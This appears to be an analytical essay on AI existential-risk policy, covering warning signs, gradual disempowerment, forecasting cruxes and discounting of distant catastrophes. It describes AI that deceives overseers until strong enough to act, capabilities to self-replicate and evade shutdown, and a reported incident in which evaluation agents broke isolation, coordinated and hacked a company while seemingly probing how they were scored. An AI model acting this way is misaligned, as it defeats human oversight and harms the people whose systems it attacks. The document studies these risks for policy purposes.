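Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on a path to existential catastrophe, and assumes that a safe path would certainly produce no warning signs. Let *q* be the chance that a dangerous path would also produce none for twenty years. If twenty years pass without warning signs, the official can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update the chance of danger to 0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9).

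If *q* is 0.9, the official's estimate falls from 10% to 9.1%. If *q* is 0.3, it falls to 3.2%. Twenty years without warning signs can therefore cut the estimate by about two-thirds or barely change it, depending on how likely signs were to have appeared by now if the danger were real.

The absence of warning signs also changes how the remaining risk is divided among different paths to catastrophe. Suppose half of the official's 10% comes from paths with a *q* of 0.9 and half from paths with a *q* of 0.3. Twenty years without warning signs reduce the total to about 6.3%, three-quarters of which comes from the paths that tend to give no warning. The official should worry less overall, but should also expect less help from the kind of monitoring that has found nothing so far.

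If harmless AI also causes false alarms, so that a safe path has only an 80% chance of staying quiet, the estimate for a *q* of 0.3 falls to 4% instead of 3.2%. For a *q* of 0.9, it rises slightly, to 11%, which would be correct if dangerous systems hid their faults better than safe ones did.

The rule also applies to people who are worried. If they would treat an accident as evidence of danger, they have to treat the lack of accidents as evidence of safety, however weak. Most of the real disagreement is about *q*, which could be high on two kinds of path.

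### Danger that begins above some level of capability

An AI system may behave well because it is safe, or because it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. In the most familiar scenario, a system with the wrong goals deceives people until it can win, then acts abruptly. Until then, it looks much like a safe system. Years of good behaviour by weak systems therefore do not test whether a more powerful one will be safe.

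On this path, the number of years without warning signs matters less than how much more capable AI became during them. In a simple example, capability runs from 0 to 100, and danger is equally likely to begin at any point and obvious as soon as it does. If capability rises from 0 to 20 in twenty years without warning signs, *q* is 0.8 and the official's estimate falls only from 10% to 8.2%. If it rises to 70, *q* is 0.3 and the estimate falls to 3.2%. The absence of warning signs is therefore least reassuring when progress is slow, which is also when the danger is most likely to be distant.

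In the 2023 experiment run by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics trusted people to notice danger in time and doubted that it would arrive so suddenly. Their doubt has some merit, because a system that misjudges its own strength might make a clumsy attempt to cause harm and get caught. But people would learn about stronger systems from that attempt only if those systems had similar faults.

### Losing control through many small decisions

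*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the other quiet path, which requires neither a sudden jump in ability nor an AI that seeks power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and around 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives citizens influence even where they cannot vote.

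Their argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems, such as governments and markets, mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems depend on their work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
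5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change laws.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

Each decision along the way could be sensible. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human analysts may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil money, hardly tax their citizens, and so can neglect them.

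This path could give little warning because its early stages would involve no accidents and would look like success. People might grow richer from investments or state payments while their share of economic power shrank. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and explain the laws.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who drew the distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes, describes a version with more visible harms. According to the summary in *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026), these include manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. People would notice each harm but might not see that together they amount to an existential danger, so *q* is high only for an observer who dismisses each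 one as an ordinary problem.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path from the spread of AI, through the loss of jobs, to people who can't afford to survive. The last stage would be obvious, but by then it might be too late to reverse the process.

A gradual loss of control could also happen soon. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

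### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička objects that these accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. People form movements, fight over new technology and change course. They also react to what they expect, so a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička therefore thinks the worst disruption might come before very powerful AI exists, from people anticipating it.

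If so, a gradual loss of control would cause visible unrest, and decades without it would be better evidence of safety than Kulveit and colleagues imply. But Jedlička's historical examples, including the growth of modern weapons, come from times when governments and employers still needed people. Strikes and mutinies worked because somebody had to do the work or fire the guns. Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI would remove this leverage, and that a state with advanced AI might stop protests before they began. Unrest would also be an ambiguous sign, since voters could be furious about lost jobs whether or not humanity was losing control.

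*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, questions whether everyone would lose power if AI did what its developers intended. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax any income that went to AI at more than 50%. On this view, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people. The post estimates that everyone losing power while AI works as intended is about a tenth as likely as either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

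That is a serious objection to step six, but it may overstate how well property protects people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Relying on taxes also has a drawback, since citizens who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer needs them. Permanent control of the world by a small group could also be an existential catastrophe in itself.

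*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving much of the work on this problem until later. People might notice an AI takeover only when it was too late to respond, but with a slow problem they would have time to understand it and powerful AI to help them solve it. This is persuasive for the later stages, when hungry people would have every reason to act, but less so for the early ones, when most people would be getting richer and might not think there was a problem.

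Better measurements could lower *q*. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture comes from people. But all of these could change in the same way if things were going well. The forum post argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be a great improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. A rising share of AI decisions is therefore weak evidence of danger. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking whether democratic processes still affect outcomes, which is a more direct test of the danger. For example, if voters elect a party that promises to change how AI runs a welfare office, researchers can check whether the office changes.

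### The dispute over a fire alarm

Even when signs appear, people may not act on them. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

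Yudkowsky concludes that people who see smoke stay put because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm, because people will always be able to dispute the evidence that it is near.

Yudkowsky adds that experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. But Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts misjudge how far away a breakthrough is. His evidence also concerns when AGI will arrive, and people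 could agree that it had arrived and still dispute whether it was dangerous.

Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that real fire alarms are a poor model because people often ignore them, and that groups often act on disputed evidence without an alarm. The 2023 experiment gives her some support. Three participants lowered their estimates because public and official concern was growing, and that concern had grown without any undeniable alarm.

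Both could be right about different people, since some will respond to disputed evidence and others will wait for proof. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the stricter people's standard for a warning, the less they can conclude from not having had one. Those who count only signs that nobody can dispute will see no warning on almost every dangerous path, so for them *q* will be close to one.

### Choosing the signs in advance

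People can avoid arguing over every sign by agreeing beforehand which events would matter, as the participants in the 2023 experiment tried to do with their cruxes. They and the organisers came up with about 250 candidate questions. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

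Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, the amount by which its answer should be expected to improve a person's forecast. Let *u* be someone's present estimate of catastrophe and *p* the chance that the event happens. Let *a* be the estimate if it does and *b* the estimate if it doesn't. The value is

*p* · *D*(*a*, *u*) + (1 − *p*) · *D*(*b*, *u*),

where *D*(*x*, *u*) = *x* log(*x*/*u*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *u*)) measures how far the new estimate is from the old one.

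In one example, a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, the person's estimate of catastrophe rises to 28%, and otherwise it falls to 15.7%. Learning whether this happens is worth about 2% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That is low, but close to the value of the concerned group's best question. A question about an event that would terrify everyone can be worth even less if the event is very unlikely.

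For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters raising their estimates of the risk, and the concerned group from five named alignment researchers lowering theirs. If those researchers did lower their estimates, the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but as in the smoky room, a group whose members all watch one another may be slow to react.

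The question that brought the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan effectively how to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and evade being switched off outside a controlled setting. It was the most effective question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one pair:

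| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

By the researchers' measure, the expected gap after 2030 is 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than before. (A simple weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7.) This pair would move further apart if evaluators made the finding, and closer together only if they found nothing, because the concerned participant would then become less worried.

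The figures also imply that the concerned participant expects evaluators to find nothing by 2030 in 58% of the worlds that end in catastrophe and 72% of those that don't. For the sceptic, the figures are 83% and 85%. Finding nothing by 2030 would therefore change the concerned participant's estimate of the risk only a little, and the sceptic's hardly at all.

Most of the disagreement would therefore outlast 2030, partly because seventy years would remain in which things could go wrong and partly because the groups began so far apart. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out when it published the results that if one question could be expected to settle most of the dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Several events together might move people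 further, but nobody asked about combinations. A government is unlikely to learn from the evidence of the next few years which side is right.

Better questions would help somewhat. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which plausible events would most change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. A conditional tree records the answers as branches, so an expert can say what would matter in 2050 if a certain event had happened by 2030. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, which eight superforecasters then rated.

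The questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. One of the best asked whether AI systems in any country would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or stop at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. For the superforecasters, the answer was 3.6% as informative as knowing whether extinction would occur, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions. However, this question could detect only a blatant loss of human control. The comparison also slightly overstates the new method's advantage, since forecasting sites don't choose their questions for this purpose, and it relies on only eight raters.

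### Red flags and green flags

Value of information gives little weight to unlikely events, but a government also needs to know which events should alarm it if they occur. Rosenberg and colleagues called these events red flags and called reassuring events green flags. Before any of these events had occurred, the median sceptic put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

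| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI disasters, the second much larger | Sceptics | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | Sceptics | 0.3–0.4% | 1–1.5% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Sceptics | 5% | 0.05% |
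| Countries enforce a pause in AI development for six months | Sceptics | 3% | 0.09% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% |
| Developers build a language model that provably never describes violence | Concerned | 10% | 8% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% |

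(The ranges for the election are there because Rosenberg and colleagues give two slightly different sets of figures.)

The sceptics' red flags are all demonstrations of harm or dangerous ability. The first requires one event that kills 10,000 people or does $1 billion in damage, and another within three years that kills 100,000 or does $10 billion. Even then, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1.3%, far below where the concerned group started. The concerned group's green flags mostly involve theoretical progress, which the sceptics tended not to trust. A solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate by more than nine-tenths but would not change the sceptics'.

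However, people may not react as they predicted. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the two disasters, their median estimate of catastrophe if both occurred was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, so the disasters had changed from a red flag, which raises the estimate, to a green one, which lowers it. Participants disagreed about whether such disasters would show that AI was out of control or would frighten governments into acting in time. Concerned participants also expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the experiment because of policymakers' growing interest. The flags are a useful list of things to watch, but the numbers attached to them are rough.

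### Which signs have appeared by late 2026

One crux was whether AI would solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, and OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem clearly met it. The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. But by the participants' own estimates, it should hardly change their views of the danger. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk if AI solved such a problem was 0.12%. The concerned group's was 20%, slightly lower than its estimate if AI did not.

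The incidents of July 2026 are more directly relevant to danger. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that hundreds had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

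It was far smaller than what Rosenberg and colleagues meant by those words, an event that killed more than 10,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage within three days. It also doesn't meet the crux on replication and shutdown, because unauthorised cooperation and a break-in don't establish that a model can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off in the wild, all of which the crux requires.

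The incident comes closest to another crux, which was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour. Hacking on its own initiative counts as power-seeking, so that condition is arguably met, although the agents were already taking part in a hacking exercise. OpenAI would also need to have tried to disable or destroy the system in response, and stopping a test would probably not be enough. The sceptics had given the whole event a 5% chance, and the concerned group 30%.

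The green flags have not appeared. Investment in AI has grown enormously since 2021, and no international agreement has paused development. Paul Christiano is one of the five researchers whose change of mind would most reassure the concerned group, but his warning in September 2026 gave no sign that his views had changed.

It is not clear whether the sceptics have changed their estimates. The crux about superforecasters changing their minds is whether their median estimate will have reached 5% when they are asked again in 2030. By their own reckoning, nothing that has happened so far should take them close to that. Even if the crux about disabling a power-seeking system were fully met, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.2%. A sceptic whose estimate has barely changed since 2023 may therefore be consistent, and isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence.

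The same incident can also widen the gap between people's estimates. Suppose everyone agrees an event like the one in July is twice as likely on a dangerous path as on a safe one. A sceptic would then go from 0.12% to 0.24%, the official who began at 10% would go to 18%, and a concerned participant would go from 20% to 33%. Nobody knows whether two is the right factor. People who think the agents were merely optimising for a better score, and would have done much the same on a safe path, would put the factor close to one.

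## How much a harm decades away should count

An official who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to weigh a harm in the 2050s against a cost in this year's budget. Governments usually do this by discounting. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a loss *t* years away keeps 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ of its weight. A loss thirty years away keeps 41% of its weight at 3% and 13% at 7%. Using 7% instead of 3% has about the same effect as dividing the probability of catastrophe by three.

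### How economists set the rate

Economists often derive the rate from the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *μg*

Here *δ* is pure time preference, the extra weight people give to having something sooner, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *μ* measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If *μ* is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.

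HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) supplements the Green Book, the British government's guide to appraising public spending. It uses an annual discount rate of 3.5%, the sum of 0.5% for preferring benefits sooner (*δ*), 1% for catastrophic and other systemic risks, and 2% for people becoming richer. The last figure is the growth rate of consumption per person (*g* = 2%) multiplied by the percentage by which the value of extra consumption falls when consumption rises by 1% (*μ* = 1).

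Most of that rate comes from expected economic growth, which is a good reason to discount for most projects. At 2% growth, people will be about 80% richer in thirty years, so an extra £100 will matter less to them than it does to people now. But a person's death is no less bad because they are rich. For effects on life and health, HM Treasury therefore left out the growth term and used 1.5%, at which a harm thirty years away counts 64% as much as the same harm today. Growth is an even worse reason to discount extinction, because extinction would kill the people who were expected to be richer.

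The discount rate's allowance for catastrophic risk can also mislead. It is fair to discount a safety programme's benefits because another disaster might strike first and make the programme useless. But an official who includes the danger from AI in that allowance is discounting the programme's benefits because of the danger it is meant to prevent.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), commissioned by HM Treasury, recommended dropping the separate discount rate for health. Analysts would value health in money, raise that value as people get richer, and apply the ordinary rate. If the value of a life rises by 2% a year, a 3.5% rate works out at roughly 1.5%, close to the separate health rate. An analyst who forgets to raise the value of health over time will discount future deaths too heavily.

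### Why the rate should fall with distance

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that an analyst who is unsure of the right discount rate should average the weights that the candidate rates give to a future loss, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A loss a century away keeps 37% of its weight at 1% and less than 1% at 5%. The average is about 19%, which is what a single rate of 1.7% would give. The equivalent single rate is 2.4% for a loss thirty years away and almost 3% for a loss one year away. It falls as the loss gets more distant because a far-off loss has so little weight at 5% that the average depends almost entirely on the 1% case.

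How far the discount rate should fall over time is an empirical question. Freeman and Groom found that the ups and downs of British consumption since 1830 justify very little decline by themselves. A larger decline depends on the possibility that growth will settle at a lower level for a long time, which many of the people they surveyed expected. They recommended a rate of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75, and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. Beyond that, they thought small errors in the rate mattered so much that analysts should stop using a standard rate and examine people's welfare directly.

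The British government cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in its October 2026 budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Freeman and Groom also proposed a rate of 1.5% for projects that act as insurance for society, such as preparing for pandemics or averting the largest terrorist attacks. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe looks much like those examples.

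American guidance has mostly used two rates since 2003, 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximates how people trade present consumption against future consumption, and the 7% rate approximates the return on private investment that a policy might displace. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2%, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to restore the older guidance. An American official could therefore give a harm in thirty years less than a third of the weight that a British official would.

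### An ordinary cost-benefit calculation

To compare deaths with money, governments use the value of a statistical life. If people will pay an average of $1,300 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them will pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers estimate such figures from surveys, from what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites the $11.8 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2021. The $13 million here is that figure roughly adjusted for inflation since then.

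Suppose a measure lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, it prevents 34,000 deaths on average, a benefit worth about $442 billion at $13 million per death. If the deaths would occur in thirty years, the value of that benefit today depends on how the government discounts it.

| Discounting over 30 years | Weight left | Benefit of the measure |
|---|---|---|
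| 7% a year | 13% | $58 billion |
| 3% a year | 41% | $182 billion |
| 1.5% a year | 64% | $283 billion |
| 3% a year, with the value of a life rising by 2% a year | 75% | $330 billion |

A measure that costs $50 billion would pass a cost-benefit test at every discount rate considered, while one that costs $200 billion would pass only at the lower rates. Neither result depends on the value of generations who would never exist if humanity died out.

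The calculation includes some people who are not alive yet, perhaps a third of the Americans who will be living in thirty years. Counting them requires no unusual moral theory, because the catastrophe would kill them, and governments routinely count the deaths of people born after a rule takes effect. But an official who counted only today's citizens would calculate a smaller benefit, and the later the harm came, the smaller that benefit would be.

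### Two estimates of what to spend

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than the tenth of humanity in the LEAP forecasts. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

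"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role" proposes a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go on defences against pandemics, and up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance. If the package lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $646 billion, even with a low value of $7 million for each life, a 7% discount rate, and no benefit until the end of the decade. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits to them alone would exceed the cost.

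The result depends on the catastrophe being close. If the same benefit arrived after forty years instead of ten, it would be worth about $85 billion at a 7% discount rate and $389 billion at 3%, both less than the package might cost. If each life were valued at $11.8 million, the package would pass at 3% but still fail at 7%. The AI part is much cheaper, though. At 3% and $13 million a life, spending $10 billion on it now against a harm thirty years away would be justified if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by at least about 1 in 180,000.

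The economist Charles Jones arrives at far larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of people. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

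In Jones's main case, there is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a year's national output would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, even if future generations count for nothing. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in a third.

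In the model, spending is worthwhile if the product of two numbers is above 1. The first is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate, multiplied by the number of years available. The second is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a share of their annual income. In the main case these are 5 and 0.6, so the product is 3. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best policy is to spend nothing. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment put the chance at 0.12% for the whole period to 2100, so on their figures the best policy under the model would be to spend nothing over the next decade.

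This case is also weaker when the danger is further away. Jones reduces the value of a life to account for the years a person will have lived before the danger arrives. A 40-year-old with forty years left will have only thirty left after a decade, so the value of that life falls from $10 million to $7.5 million. Extending his method to a danger thirty years away would give $2.5 million, and at forty years it would give nothing. Using a 40-year-old for everyone exaggerates the decline, because many younger people would still be alive, but a government that counts only its present citizens still has less reason to act against a later harm.

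### Where the calculations are weakest

The two estimates differ greatly in how much risk reduction a dollar buys. In Jones's main case, spending 1% of one year's American output, about $290 billion, lowers the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume about twenty times as much reduction per dollar. Some difference is reasonable, because their package covers more dangers and they think governments have neglected the cheapest measures. But neither figure is based on measurements of what such spending achieved.

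Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes their claim clearer, but the claim is still a judgement. Nobody can yet test whether a rule written this year will restrain an AI system built in the 2050s, the way researchers can test whether a vaccine works or a laboratory leaks.

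The measure could also raise the risk, for example by speeding up a race between countries. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.002 percentage points, and the benefit at a 3% discount rate falls from $182 billion to $36 billion. An official who thinks the two chances are equal has no reason to pay for the measure. For a distant danger, doubt about whether a measure helps can easily matter more than the discount rate.

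The figure of $13 million per life comes from studies of small risks, about the size of a cut of 0.01 percentage points. It can't be applied directly to a large risk, because at $13 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about 150 times the country's annual output, which they could never pay. Jones deals with this by making each remaining dollar more valuable as people give up more of their income. Without that correction, the recommended spending under a rough version of his formula is 40% of output instead of 15.8%.

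Adding up individual lives also values extinction the same as millions of separate fatal accidents, although many people might pay extra for humanity to survive. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences. This method would also assign no cost to a permanent loss of control to AI that killed nobody, unless analysts separately estimated how much people would pay to keep governing themselves.

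### The case from future generations

Some philosophers think these calculations leave out most of what a catastrophe would destroy. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. The best-known argument that extinction would be an overwhelming loss draws partly on that work. Shulman and Thornley set it out in three premises: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better.

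The first premise requires only a modest chance of a long future. If ten billion people lived in each century for a million years, that would be 100 trillion lives. Even with a 1% chance of such a future, the expected number of lives would be one trillion, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today.

The second premise is harder to assess. Most people seem glad to be alive, but nobody knows whether that will be true in a million years, or under a government that nobody can remove. For this reason, some longtermists prioritize preventing future suffering.

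Many people reject the third premise. They accept that it is good to make existing people happier but doubt that it is good to create more happy people, since someone who never exists misses nothing. Survey respondents have tended to say that creating a happy person is good, but that is a much weaker view than thinking present people should make large sacrifices for it. The premise also matters less if the catastrophe is a permanent loss of control that people survive, because future people would exist anyway and the question would be how well they live.

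The argument also needs a very low rate of pure time preference. At *δ* = 0.5%, with a steady population, the entire future counts for about as much as 200 years would without discounting. That is still a lot, but the millions of years in the first premise become almost irrelevant. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, called it wrong to use pure time preference when a decision transfers wealth irreversibly from future people to present ones. HM Treasury therefore told analysts to repeat their calculations without pure time preference for horizons beyond fifty years. Freeman and Groom recommended ending that practice and reporting the undiscounted benefits over time instead, so that officials could discuss fairness separately.

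Finally, longtermists have to show that something people do now would change the far future, and in a direction they can predict.

### If the danger never goes away

David Thorstad raises a different objection, which applies even if all those premises are true. He argues that if existential risk stays high, a humanity that survives this century will probably die out in a later one, which makes reducing the risk now less valuable. People who think the risk is high usually conclude that reducing it is extremely valuable.

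Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Lowering the risk in this century alone by one percentage point adds 0.01*v*/*r*. That gain equals the value of one century if *r* is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if *r* is 20%. Even removing this century's entire 20% risk adds only the value of one century.

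Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100 centuries, 2,000 times as much as when the risk stays at 20%. AI could produce such a drop if, as McAleese assumes, a safe superintelligence would remove most other dangers. But the argument works only if the drop is very large and lasts for a very long time.

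In the 2023 experiment, the concerned group gave a 1% chance of a grave AI outcome between 2200 and 3023, or about 0.12% a century. If that were the only risk and it continued indefinitely, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point would add about eight centuries to humanity's expected future. The sceptics gave 20% for the same years, or about 2.7% a century, so the same reduction would add just over a third of a century. Both gains might be larger, because the forecasts include outcomes from which humanity could recover. But even eight centuries is far less than the millions of years that make the longtermist case so strong.

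Thorstad's objection only slightly weakens the ordinary calculation, which mostly concerns people's own lifetimes. For someone who would otherwise live another forty years, a continuing risk of 20% a century would reduce expected remaining life by only about 4%.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose again that the future could contain 100 trillion lives. A project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving that future saves 100 lives on average, so on this measure it beats a clinic that is certain to save fifty. Many people find this absurd. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, or from a slight chance of doing harm. As in Pascal's wager, a large enough prize can make up for a tiny chance of winning it, so anyone who wanted money for a doubtful project could always describe a larger future.

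Officials could ignore any chance below some cut-off, but they might then dismiss a thousand small projects that each reduce a risk by less than the cut-off and together reduce it substantially. They could instead limit how much any outcome can be worth, though someone would have to choose the limit.

People who worry about AI can fairly reply that their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points is a change of one in 10,000, and people wear seat belts against risks of about that size. But the estimate of how many people will ever live can also depend on a tiny probability. If most of the expected lives come from a one-in-a-million chance that humanity spreads across the galaxy, the conclusion depends on that chance even when the risk from AI is 10%.

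Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, think governments should not base policy on the claim that losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss. That claim would justify taxing people heavily, cutting pensions and medical care, and building sealed colonies whose residents could never leave, all for very small reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a government. One can value future generations without going that far, but an official then needs to know how much weight to give them, and the argument doesn't supply a figure.

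Their alternative is to count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people, as American agencies have sometimes done for other moral commitments. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, so the case for them rests almost entirely on concern for future people.

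### Which decisions depend on future generations

The $10 trillion ban on releasing AI models and the $1 billion research programme show how much the answer can vary. The table gives the chance of extinction above which each measure is worth its cost, using the same invented figures as before.

| | Harm now | In 30 years, at 3% | In 30 years, at 7% | In 30 years, at 3%, if extinction counts 1,000 times as much |
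|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.0125% | 0.03% | 0.095% | 0.00003% |
| Ban | 1.25% | 3.03% | 9.5% | 0.003% |

The research is justified at both discount rates, even with the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and no weight on future generations. The concerned group's estimate of 20% would also justify the ban at both rates. These comparisons are rough because they place all the risk thirty years from now, while the forecasts cover the whole period to 2100.

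The case for the ban is less clear for almost everyone else. The AI experts' estimate of 3% would justify it if the harm were immediate, but not quite if the harm were thirty years away and discounted at 3% a year. For anyone whose estimate is between 0.003% and about 3%, the ban is worthwhile at that discount rate only if extinction is much worse than the deaths it causes.

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy would, because it already justifies the most effective measures and further spending has diminishing returns. That is plausible for dangers in the next decade. The gap between the two approaches widens for later harms, because discounting gives those harms less weight in the ordinary calculation. A harm a century from now keeps about 8% of its weight under the discounting schedule that Freeman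 and Groom recommended, and about 0.1% at a 7% annual discount rate. Almost nobody alive today would live to suffer it, so the case for paying to prevent it depends on how much present citizens care about the people who come after them.

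## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

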